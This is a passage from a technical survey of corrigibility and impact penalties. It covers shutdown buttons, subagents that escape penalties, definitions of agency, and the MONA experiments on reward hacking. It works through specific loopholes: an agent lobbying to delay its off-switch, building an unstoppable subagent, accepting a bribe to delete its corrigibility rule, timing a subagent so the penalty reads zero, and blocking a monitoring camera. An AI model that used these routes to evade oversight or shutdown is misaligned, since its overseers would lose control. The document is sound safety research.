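### Randomness that an agent would keep

A quantilizer might also remove its own randomness. The expected utility of a random choice is the average over its options, so it can't exceed that of the best one. An agent that chooses at random between options worth 10 and 8 expects 9, but it could get 10 by always taking the first. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a 2023 post, argues against the usual conclusion that every safety method based on random choice fails once the agent can rewrite itself.

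The post replaces the utility function with an infrafunction, which can be understood as a set of utility functions. The agent doesn't know which one in the set is right and prepares for the worst. If μ is the distribution from which it draws its actions, the value of μ is

min over V in the set of E_μ[V]

To obtain a quantilizer, start with the utility function U that the agent can see and a base distribution ν. The set contains every V for which the average of |U − V| under ν is at most ε. In other words, the agent believes that U contains errors that it can't correct, but that these errors are small on average under the base distribution. The worst case then works out as

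E_μ[U] − ε · max over a of μ(a)/ν(a)

The second term is the largest probability ratio multiplied by a weight, as in Kosoy's formula for quantilal control. Suppose there are ten actions, equally likely under ν, with scores of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and let ε = 0.5. If the agent always takes the top action, the entire error might lie in that action. Since its base probability is 0.1, its score could be too high by 0.5/0.1 = 5 points. Spreading the choice over more actions reduces the possible loss:

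| Random choice among | Average score | Largest possible loss | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Top 2 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Top 3 | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| Top 4 | 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 |

The agent does best by choosing at random among the top three, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 0.3. No single action has a worst-case value above 5, so the agent would do worse if it stopped randomizing. Other ways of measuring the distance between U and V produce agents that fall between quantilizers and maximizers.

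The post also proves that if the agent updates its infrafunction by a particular rule after each observation, it can never do better, judged from the start, by switching to a different goal. To apply the rule, the agent has to keep track of what it would have done in situations that didn't arise, because a utility function that is already doing well in those situations needs less attention in this one.

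These results give the agent a reason to keep its own goal and randomness, but not a reason to avoid building a maximizer. If people build maximizers 1% of the time, that behaviour is fairly familiar under an infrafunction based on human policies, and the agent can still choose it.

A designer could instead define the set of utility functions over what happens in the world. A plan would then count as risky if a helper pushed the world into unfamiliar states, even if the agent itself did nothing unusual. The limit would cover helpers without naming them, but it would also cover people. Because unfamiliar states would count as risky whoever caused them, the agent would have a reason to stop humans from causing them.

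### Passing on the off-switch

A more direct approach is to require that every successor has the same safety property. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
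2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious way to meet the fourth requirement, which is to penalize the agent for building anything without a shutdown button. They also reject similar penalties for deception. A penalized agent still has something to gain from a helper that nobody can stop, so it searches for one that the penalty's definition misses. They consider this search dangerous even if the designer expects it to fail, and they want an agent that has no reason to search.

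One approach is to make the agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. If the agent values shutting down too little, it will try to keep the button from being pressed, and if it values shutting down too much, it will try to get it pressed. The designer therefore makes being shut down and continuing to run worth the same to the agent. But an agent with no preference about its own button may also have no reason to make sure the subagents it builds have one.

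### A stoppable line and an unstoppable one

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how this happens in a simulated car factory. The agent can make ten cars per time step, either petrol or electric. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's score until people press a button to end petrol production, and subtracts 2 after that. An electric car always adds 1. People will press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can make nine cars per step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay. It can perfectly predict both when people will press the button and how lobbying will change that.

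Left alone, the agent lobbies. Holtman corrects this with a single payment at the moment of the press:

payment = (value of continuing under the old reward) − (value of continuing under the new reward)

The agent now expects the same total whether or not people press the button, so it stops trying to influence whether they do. Until they press it, the agent plans roughly as if they never will.

At the third step, Holtman lets the agent build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, which makes ten petrol cars per step. The agent can choose a subagent that stops when it receives a signal or one that never stops, and both cost the same. Four kinds of agent behave as follows:

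| Agent | Line it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full payment | Either one | No |
| Full payment, plus a penalty for making the new goal unachievable | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the payment | Stoppable | A little |

The agent without a payment foresees that it would lose 20 per step after the button press if it built an unstoppable line, so it builds the stoppable one. The full payment makes an agent accept the button, but it also removes the agent's reason to build a helper that people can stop. If the helper makes the future worse under the new reward, the payment grows by the same amount and cancels the loss.

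Before the press, the third agent loses 10,000 at any step that leaves the world in a state where an agent with the new reward couldn't score at least 5. An unstoppable line creates such a state, because the 10 per step from electric cars can't make up for the 20 per step lost on petrol cars. The fourth agent gets back only part of its losses, so it still cares somewhat about what happens after the press. This leads it to choose the stoppable line, but also to lobby.

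None of the four has this reason to build a stoppable line if the second line makes only petrol engines. The new reward counts finished petrol cars, so spare engines don't lower it. The penalty covers a helper only if the helper interferes with something the reward measures.

Holtman also suggests that society could make stoppable components cheaper than unstoppable ones, and that a designer could penalize unstoppable subagents directly. The designer would then have to define "stopped" and decide which processes count as the agent's creations. For example, suppose the agent subsidizes a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. After someone presses the stop button, the agent should presumably end the subsidy, but it's not clear that it should close the club.

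Holtman proves that the third agent obeys the button in a broad class of simulated worlds, but the proof doesn't establish the fourth requirement. For that, Holtman assumes that agents will generally prefer helpers they can stop. This is plausible when the future is uncertain and keeping control takes few resources, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for an engine line that the agent expects to need forever.

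The proof also assumes that the agent's chosen actions leave its own reward function unchanged. In another simulation, the agent can change it. The agent has the full payment but no penalty for changing its reward function, and a visitor offers it free petrol cars if it deletes the payment rule from that function. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six, and its successor then lobbies against the button. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. The penalty increases the number of cars needed to persuade the agent but doesn't rule out an unrestrained successor. It also compares only the agent's own reward function before and after, so it wouldn't apply if the agent built a separate machine with a different one.

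### Proofs about agents that start other agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that the task score can't outweigh the safety scores. The agent can also start other agents through an action called spawn. The paper's definition of corrigibility requires every spawned agent, and every agent it spawns in turn, to meet the same safety conditions.

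The main theorem limits the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned its scores imperfectly. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent would choose to pass its values on. The theorem's definition of spawn gives each new agent the five scores unchanged. This is sensible if developers control the only way to start an agent, but it doesn't cover a helper that the agent assembles from ordinary files or machine parts without using spawn. A human still approves each action, but this protects against such a helper only if the human recognizes what the agent is building. The low-impact score may also register the effects.

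The theorem also requires a very short-sighted agent, because a safety gain now has to outweigh anything that could follow from it later. Nayebi calculates that the discount factor γ can be as high as about 1/3 in the best case, and proposes clipping the rewards if it is higher. The theorem's own conditions are stricter than that. If α₁ to α₄ are the weights of the four safety scores, the condition for the low-impact score requires at least that

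α₄ > 2 · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄) · γ/(1 − γ)

Since α₄ is the smallest of the four, their sum is more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward one step away then counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one, so the agent can hardly plan. The bound also weakens quickly with time. At γ = 0.1, it multiplies the errors in the learned scores by 11,111 over five rounds, before a further factor is applied for the safety margins.

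If an attacker alters a descendant so that it no longer has the five scores, no general test can decide whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by imagining an agent that does something forbidden if a given program finishes running and otherwise does nothing. A test that worked for every such agent could determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. A tester can still check the agent over a fixed number of steps by simulating it many times. But the test in the proof passes an agent if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter, so it could miss a rare failure.

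In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to remove the motive that Soares and colleagues worried about before adding a penalty. The agent gets a free option to refuse any correction to itself or its descendant agents. Its reward for an action is the long-run value the action would have if the agent refused all corrections, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent then gains nothing by preventing corrections, since it already receives the value it would get by refusing them, and it earns the bonus by letting them through. It also considers only the reward for its present action, so it has no reason to protect its future goal.

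For example, suppose the values of all available actions lie between 0 and 10. Doing a job alone is worth 6, building a helper that people can correct is worth 9, and building one that they can't correct is worth 10. The correctable helper is worth less only because somebody might correct it, so it is also worth 10 once the agent values it as if it could refuse those corrections. Hudson then subtracts a penalty larger than the whole range of values, say 11, from every action that creates an uncorrectable agent. The correctable helper is now worth 10 + δ and the uncorrectable one −1 + δ, so the agent builds the correctable one and accepts corrections to it.

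Hudson proves that this goal makes the agent build only correctable helpers, which must themselves build only correctable helpers, and so on. The proof assumes that the designer already knows which actions create uncorrectable agents. As a rough substitute for now, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. The agent gets no penalty for building an uncorrectable helper in an unlisted way. In the example, that helper would be worth 10 + δ, the same as the correctable one, so the agent would have no special reason to look for it but would choose it if it were even slightly easier to build.

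## Whether impact penalties can be repaired without defining a subagent

Hudson's penalty works only if the designer already knows which actions create an uncorrectable agent. Much of the appeal of impact penalties is that they need no list of such actions. Victoria Krakovna, whose team proposed relative reachability, has argued that a designer who chooses the baseline and the auxiliary goals well never has to define a subagent. Armstrong thinks that building a subagent can still be the option with the lowest penalty. Turner has revised AUP to close the loophole, but one counterexample still applies to the revised versions.

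### Recognizing only the starting state

Krakovna and Armstrong debated the question in 2020, in the comments on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. In their example, inaction rollouts did not detect the subagent. Krakovna said this was because only the agent itself could earn the auxiliary reward and because the subagent never went to the red button. If any robot could earn the reward and the subagent did press the button, the rollout would include the press, and the agent would incur a penalty for building the subagent.

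Krakovna therefore advised choosing auxiliary goals that a subagent is bound to achieve and that the agent wouldn't achieve by doing nothing. One such goal rewards reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. In a world where nothing else moves, the rollout without a subagent stays in that state forever, while the rollout with a subagent leaves it.

Armstrong replied that the designer would then have to identify subagents in general, which he suspects is impossible. Krakovna disagreed, arguing that the designer only has to distinguish the starting state from all other states, whatever those contain.

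Armstrong also raised an objection that is harder to answer. The penalty for building a subagent has to be higher than the penalty for the useful plans the designer wants the agent to carry out, not just above zero.

A little algebra shows how much more it has to cost. Suppose an ordinary plan earns a reward r_plan with a penalty d_plan, while building a subagent earns more, r_sub, with a larger penalty, d_sub. If the penalty has weight ω, the agent prefers the ordinary plan both to the subagent and to doing nothing only when

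(r_sub − r_plan) / (d_sub − d_plan) < ω < r_plan / d_plan

Such a weight exists only if d_sub/r_sub is greater than d_plan/r_plan, so the subagent has to cost more per unit of reward. With r_plan = 0.5, d_plan = 0.3 and r_sub = 0.9:

| Penalty for building the subagent | Weights at which the agent chooses the ordinary plan |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.33 to 1.67 |
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.2 | none |

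A penalty of 0.5 is well above the ordinary plan's 0.3, but it's still too low. Even when a suitable weight exists, the designer may miss it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a designer who starts with a heavy penalty and lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. In the second row of the table, a designer who halves the weight from 4 to 2 and then to 1 gets an agent that does nothing at 2 and builds the subagent at 1.

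Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters, and explained that the argument was only meant to show that building a subagent doesn't avoid the penalty. But the reward for leaving the starting state doesn't help with the comparison. An agent that walks one square also leaves the starting state, so this reward increases the penalty for the ordinary plan about as much as the penalty for the subagent. To separate the two, the designer would need goals that a dangerous subagent achieves and an ordinary plan doesn't, and choosing those goals requires some idea of what the subagent would do.

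Lindner and colleagues describe another reason ordinary plans may incur large penalties. In a chaotic world, a small movement now can change the weather later, so the future after almost any action differs greatly from the future after ∅. The better an agent predicts, the more of these differences its penalty includes. If Armstrong is right that a subagent gives much finer control over the penalty than other actions do, better prediction could make the penalty for using a subagent smaller relative to the penalty for an ordinary plan.

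### A boulder rolling past the button

A designer could instead add the subagent's abilities to the penalty. In Armstrong's grid world, this would mean calculating how well the subagent could do at the auxiliary goal if it tried, and penalizing the agent when the subagent stands beside the red button. Armstrong doubts that this calculation always makes sense, because whatever the agent sends down the corridor might not be able to choose between policies. It could be a machine that only goes straight ahead, or even a boulder.

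To work out what the boulder could attain, the designer would have to suppose that it decided to turn south. But the boulder's momentum determines its path, just as a program determines the path of a robot made to go straight ahead, so neither can turn south. Both follow the laws of physics, and Armstrong asks how they differ. A designer might distinguish the robot by saying that the agent could have programmed it differently, but the agent could also have pushed the boulder in a different direction.

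A penalty that counted everything able to reach the button would count people as well as subagents. A reader of Armstrong's illustrated post noted that such a penalty could give the agent a reason to stop humans from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal. The reader concluded that a robust measure would have to encode particular facts about the environment, much as people use many rules to decide when parents are responsible for what a child breaks. Turner called responsibility a red herring and argued that simple measures already work in complex environments.

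### Steering, jumping and landing

Krakovna's argument relies on rollouts, which can heavily penalize ordinary work. On a winding road, a car crashes if its driver does nothing. Each turn of the wheel postpones the crash, so the rollouts with and without the turn differ, and the agent is penalized at every bend. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for postponing the crash by one bend and 0.5 for preventing it altogether. Steering through forty bends then adds up to a penalty of 4, while an agent that builds an autopilot and does ∅ for the rest of the journey is penalized 0.5 once.

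Krakovna pointed out this incentive. By building a subagent, the agent effectively replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline for the rest of the episode, which benefits it on a winding road. Krakovna considers this a general problem with rollouts that still needs a solution.

Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline can be unsafe too, for example when an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. They also object that a rollout allows the agent only one action before it has to stop, so an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. They suggest the rollout could follow the agent's current policy instead. This would include the landing, but if the other branch still followed ∅, every step would compare the whole remaining plan with inaction. An effect ten steps ahead would then be penalized ten times.

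### Closing the door

Later in 2020, Krakovna described a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and removing the incentive to offset. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over and break a vase if the door stays open. With stepwise rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

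The problem is worse in Krakovna's other example, where an agent has to drive along a straight road, past a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car has accelerated, the no-op action ∅ keeps it moving at a constant speed. The agent therefore incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty, but braking probably would.

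A subagent is like the moving car. The agent is penalized for the subagent's predicted effects when it switches the subagent on. Afterwards, the penalty gives the agent no reason to switch the subagent off, even if the subagent is about to do damage.

The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to brake and to close the door, because it compares the world with one where the car never moved and the door stayed shut. But it would also bring back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. The agent should undo things it did only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, and leave the task's intended results alone, but the baseline by itself doesn't distinguish between them.

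Krakovna would rely on the task reward to stop the agent from putting the vase back on the belt. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is intact, and not just once for lifting it off the belt, it loses reward by putting the vase back. If rewards are rare, the designer could instead restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns one, and use rollouts at those points and at the end.

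Lindner and colleagues doubt that the first change is enough. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns rewards throughout. An agent that keeps earning after it finishes also has a new reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that nobody has solved offsetting. They suggest using a causal model of the environment to protect only the consequences of reaching the goal, but don't know how to extend this to tasks without a goal state.

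### Checking what each action is for

Turner's first safeguard against such loopholes was intent verification, which *Towards a New Impact Measure* introduced in 2018. It checks whether each action in a plan strictly improves the agent's ability to maximize its own goal. If an action doesn't, the agent may be taking it only to get around the penalty. A commenter asked how Turner would distinguish an agent that actually keeps its impact low from one that reduces its penalty by creating a subagent, and Turner pointed to this test.

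The test works best against actions that only lower the penalty, such as an agent crippling itself. It's weaker against a subagent that also pursues the agent's goal, because building one does improve the agent's prospects. The agent can put the instructions for keeping the penalty low in the same program as the useful ones, which leaves no separate action for the test to reject. The test also seems to reject closing the front door, since that doesn't help with the shopping.

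### Measuring the agent's own goal

Commenting on *Appendix* in 2020, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement. Turner expected a solution, because the trouble seemed to come from how designers measured power and not from the difficulty of specifying human values. In late February 2020, Turner proposed a revision of AUP that used the agent's own reward function R as the only auxiliary goal:

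Penalty(s, a) = λ · | Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅) | / Q_R(s, ∅)

If an impact penalty measures the agent's ability to achieve a separate auxiliary goal, a subagent can hold that ability steady while the agent becomes far better at its real task. Turner argued that this fails when the penalty measures the agent's ability at the real task itself, because the measurement would then include any improvement.

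Strictly speaking, the agent maximizes R minus the penalty, which Turner calls R_AUP. Could it become much better at that while keeping its measured ability at R low? Turner answers with a bound that holds in every state s:

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

The penalty never adds reward, so any policy earns at least as much under R as under R_AUP. The value of the best policy under R, V_R, is therefore at least as high as the value of the best policy under R_AUP, V_AUP. If a subagent cancelled the penalty by keeping V_R low, V_AUP would have to stay low too, which would limit what the agent that built it could gain. As Turner notes, this bound still leaves some room for gains. If V_R is 100 and V_AUP is 20, V_AUP could rise fivefold without any change in V_R.

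Turner made three further changes. The formula above charges the agent for the reward it earns immediately, so Turner compared only the values of the next states. This is safe only if maximizing the immediate reward is safe, as Evan Hubinger pointed out. Turner also replaced the divisor, which grew with the agent's power and so made the penalty smaller, with the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Finally, Turner stopped penalizing losses of ability, because a modest plan often involves giving some up. The result is

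Penalty(s, a) = λ · max( E[V_R after a] − E[V_R after ∅], 0 ) / ( V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅) )

If the divisor is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing. To see how the new divisor works, suppose there is no discounting or immediate reward, and V_R would be 10 after the best action, 9.3 after a modest one and 9 after ∅. The penalty is then λ for the best action and 0.3λ for the modest one. If the agent were so capable that V_R would be 10 after the best action and 9.99 after ∅, the penalty for the best action would still be λ, even though the difference would be only 0.01.

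Turner checked the final formula in the small world with the off-switch. The model-free agent, without rollouts, had disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was at most 1. Nearly all of its penalty came from finishing, which reduced its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal to zero. With the final formula, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was at most 0.125. Finishing no longer added a penalty, but following the best route to the goal did.

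This is encouraging but limited evidence. The two formulas have different divisors, so the thresholds don't show that the new one is eight times as safe. The world also had no parts that could be used to build a subagent. Turner left open whether the formula would lead to usefully modest behaviour in richer worlds.

The final formula also keeps the half of the penalty that covers gains in power, which Armstrong had shown to be vulnerable. Since effective work incurs a penalty of up to about λ per step, an agent that does every step of a long task itself builds up a large total penalty.

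### When pausing is as good as working

The final penalty is still zero whenever the agent does ∅, so the penalty has to stop the agent before it finishes building the subagent. A reader called Ofer first raised the problem, and Armstrong described how an agent could also avoid a penalty while building the subagent.

Suppose the agent needs N turns to build the subagent, and that building it is close to the best way to maximize R. The agent gives it this program:

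- If the agent finishes on turn N, restrain the agent for one turn, then maximize R.
- If the agent finishes on turn N + 1, maximize R immediately.

At any point during construction, the agent can continue or pause for a turn. If it continues, it finishes on time but then loses a turn, and if it pauses, it finishes a turn late but loses no more turns. The subagent starts work at the same time either way, so V_R is the same after building as after ∅, and the penalty is zero.

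For example, let N = 5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the subagent's work is worth 10 from the moment it begins:

| Program | Value if the agent continues | Value if it pauses once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work at once | 5.90 | 5.31 | 0.59 |
| Use the timing rule | 5.31 | 5.31 | 0 |

By giving up one turn to avoid the penalty, the agent loses 10% of the value here, but it would lose only 0.4% at Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996. The plan has to be close to optimal but not exactly optimal, because in an exact tie the divisor would be zero and Turner's rule would make the agent pause.

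Measuring the agent's own goal doesn't help, because the subagent only has to make doing nothing look as good as building, which doesn't require hiding anything about R. Turner had thought that even a randomly chosen action could replace ∅, provided it didn't systematically make the agent better at R. The timing rule violates that condition, because pausing now leads to a more useful subagent.

Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that the basic weakness is an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no reason to do so. Turner also conceded that an agent might still build a subagent to smooth out small changes in its attainable utility, and that the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible was probably one of the main remaining problems.

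Turner nevertheless remained optimistic, because critics had repeatedly called a problem fatal to AUP, and each had turned out to be a fixable design choice. Turner cited Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after k successes in n attempts as (k + 1)/(n + 2). After ten fixes in ten attempts, the chance of fixing the next problem would be 11/12, or about 92%. But the rule treats every problem as equally hard, and one that remains after the others are fixed is probably harder than average. Turner acknowledged that a problem's persistence was evidence of its difficulty, but considered that evidence weak. Turner has since rejected a premise of the proposal, that a reward function specifies the goal of the agent trained on it. If a trained agent doesn't pursue its reward, limiting its ability to earn that reward limits its power less directly.

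### Looking for agents in a causal model

If no formula works without a definition of a subagent, perhaps researchers can define one. They would also need a definition for the rule that an agent's limit should cover whatever it builds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

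They turn this into an experiment on a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. Each ordinary variable gets a second one, called its mechanism, that describes how it responds to its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether others change in response. In their example, a mouse looking for cheese can go left or right on ice, and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right succeeds 70% of the time. If the experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The experimenter can also cut the link between the mouse's choice and its effects. If the mouse then stops adapting, it was choosing for the sake of those effects.

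By this definition the boulder isn't an agent, since it would roll in the same direction even if the blue button moved. But a thermostat isn't one either, and neither is a typical trained policy once its training has ended. Kenton and colleagues count them as agents only together with the process that created them, because the designers or the training would have produced something different if the world had been different. Likewise, the boulder and the robot that pushed it form an agent together. This links the boulder to the robot, but it doesn't give a value for what the boulder "could" have done, which is needed to calculate the penalty.

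Another limitation is that the method assigns decisions to the same agent if they serve the same utility, so it would merge a robot with a subagent that shares its goal. That could suit a designer who wants to penalize them as a unit. But the method also merged a human and a robot that shared a utility in a test case, which Kenton and colleagues list as an error to fix. They also warn that the results depend on which variables the modeller includes and how finely the model divides the world. A designer would have to make those choices before the agent had built anything.

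MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the same mouse can count as an agent or not, depending on whether the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms. They replace the yes-or-no answer with a score for how much better you can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores 0.69 (ln 2). A system that can't influence the goal scores zero.

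The boulder's score depends on the question Armstrong raised. If the model includes only one possible direction for the boulder, there is nothing to predict and the score is zero. If the model includes four directions, a boulder that always rolls toward the blue button scores ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible score for one choice among four. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the environment, and it's unclear what a different policy for a boulder would be.

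An agent could also try to build helpers that score low. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid world test, a policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 with respect to the environment's reward, while one that acted at random half the time scored 0.2. A penalty that covered only helpers above some threshold would therefore favour erratic ones. The score can also be misleadingly low if a helper pursues something that nobody thought to measure.

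An older test, by Orseau and colleagues in 2018, calculates the probability that a system is better described as an agent than as a device. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tried the test only in small grid worlds, and that it is based on the philosophical view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent. Kenton and colleagues object that such a test uses only a system's actual behavior, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

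Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, they replace a mouse looking for cheese with a stone. Since the stone can't move, its best behaviour is the same as random behaviour. They accept that the score of MacDermott and colleagues may already handle this case by giving zero to anything that can't affect its goal. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the modeller describes its choices. They also show that the calculation becomes much harder when two agents respond to each other, as an agent and a subagent watching it would, because the work can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

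Two papers on agency leave the boulder problem largely unsolved. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can mislead and that a test has to consider the process producing it. Because the paper's condition is only a necessary one, it can rule out a boulder but can't confirm that a more complicated machine is an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) holds that any notion of goal-directedness requires asking what a supposed agent would have done if its circumstances had been different. A boulder would have done nothing different, so a penalty that applied only to agents would not cover it, even when another agent had aimed it at the blue button.

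## What experiments with learning systems have tested

The arguments so far mostly concern agents that plan perfectly in worlds small enough to work through by hand. Experiments support part of these arguments by showing that trained agents learn plans whose steps look acceptable separately but together defeat the designer's purpose. The experiments described here do not settle whether a trained agent would build a helper to escape a limit.

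### AUP in five small worlds

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect. On the way to its goal, an agent could push a crate into a corner where it would stay stuck, bump into a person pacing across the room, or disable its off-switch. The fourth world was the conveyor belt where an agent may put a rescued vase back. In the fifth it could stop a pallet that was moving toward a person. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and the penalty used 30 random auxiliary reward functions. The researchers also changed one part of the design at a time:

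| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
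| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Armstrong proved that a subagent can't defeat a measure that counts only losses of ability, but in the losses-only row, such a measure let the agent disable its off-switch. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopts the stepwise baseline and counts gains as well as losses, but that change would open it to Armstrong's objection about subagents.

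These agents could only move in four directions or do nothing, so they could not build anything. Each side effect was a single event, such as touching the person, so there was no large change to split into smaller ones. Turner's later test of the revised formula used the same off-switch world, so it could not test subagents or action splitting either.

### AUP in SafeLife

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy a living cell next to it. Patterns can keep changing after the agent leaves, and the agent can disturb them just by walking past. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, states that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

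Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, attempted this with a single auxiliary reward. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent would need far too much data to learn its attainable utility for random rewards. So the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a network to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. They spent the next million steps estimating the agent's attainable utility for that reward, then froze the estimate and trained the agent for 3.9 million more steps on its task reward minus the AUP penalty.

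The task reward ignored the green cells on the grid. The researchers measured side effects by how far those cells ended up from the arrangement they would have reached without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | lower | 63% |
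| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks but earned less reward. It usually earned nothing on the task with random yellow cells. AUP's results also depended on its settings. Adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the small worlds without hurting task performance, but to the researchers' surprise, this did not hold in SafeLife with four or eight auxiliary rewards. The agent stopped moving when the penalty weight was high.

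A living pattern keeps changing after the agent that made it has left, so it could in principle do some of the agent's work. The penalty used the one-step comparison without rollouts, which misses delayed effects. SafeLife might therefore be a good place to look for simple helpers, but this experiment couldn't have identified one because it scored only damage to the green cells. A pattern that did the agent's work without touching those cells would not have changed the score.

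These agents also differ from the ones in Armstrong's examples, which search for the plan with the best score. An agent that learns by trial and error must encounter the parts of a plan during training before reward can reinforce them. In a note on the blog post about the SafeLife work, Turner, who no longer thinks that reward specifies a goal, compares reward to a learning rate for each piece of data. If agents like these don't find a loophole in five million steps, that is weak evidence that a planner looking for one would also fail.

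### Rewarding one step at a time

The clearest experiments on sequences of acceptable steps come from Google DeepMind. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high reward and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Unlike the steps in the water tank example, these don't have to be small, but a check on each step can still miss the plan because each step can be acceptable on its own.

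Kosoy and others responded to this problem by widening the limit to the whole policy. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, narrows the agent's objective to a single step instead. In place of the discounted sum of all future rewards, the agent at time t maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ)

A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without observing the action's consequences. The agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer sees the point of each step.

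In one test world, an agent on a 4×4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to deliver one box, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver both boxes. Suppose delivering one box takes 6 steps, and blocking the camera and delivering both takes 20. The first plan earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the second earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so an agent trained by ordinary learning blocks the camera.

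The approval in this world is the value of the next state to an agent that delivers one box as intended. A step toward the hole leaves 5 steps to go, so its approval is 0.95. A detour toward the camera leaves 7, so its approval is 0.93. Both moves carry the same 0.01 penalty, and neither approval includes the reward for a second box, so the MONA agent heads for the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove a general version of this. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

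### Easy tests and slanted summaries

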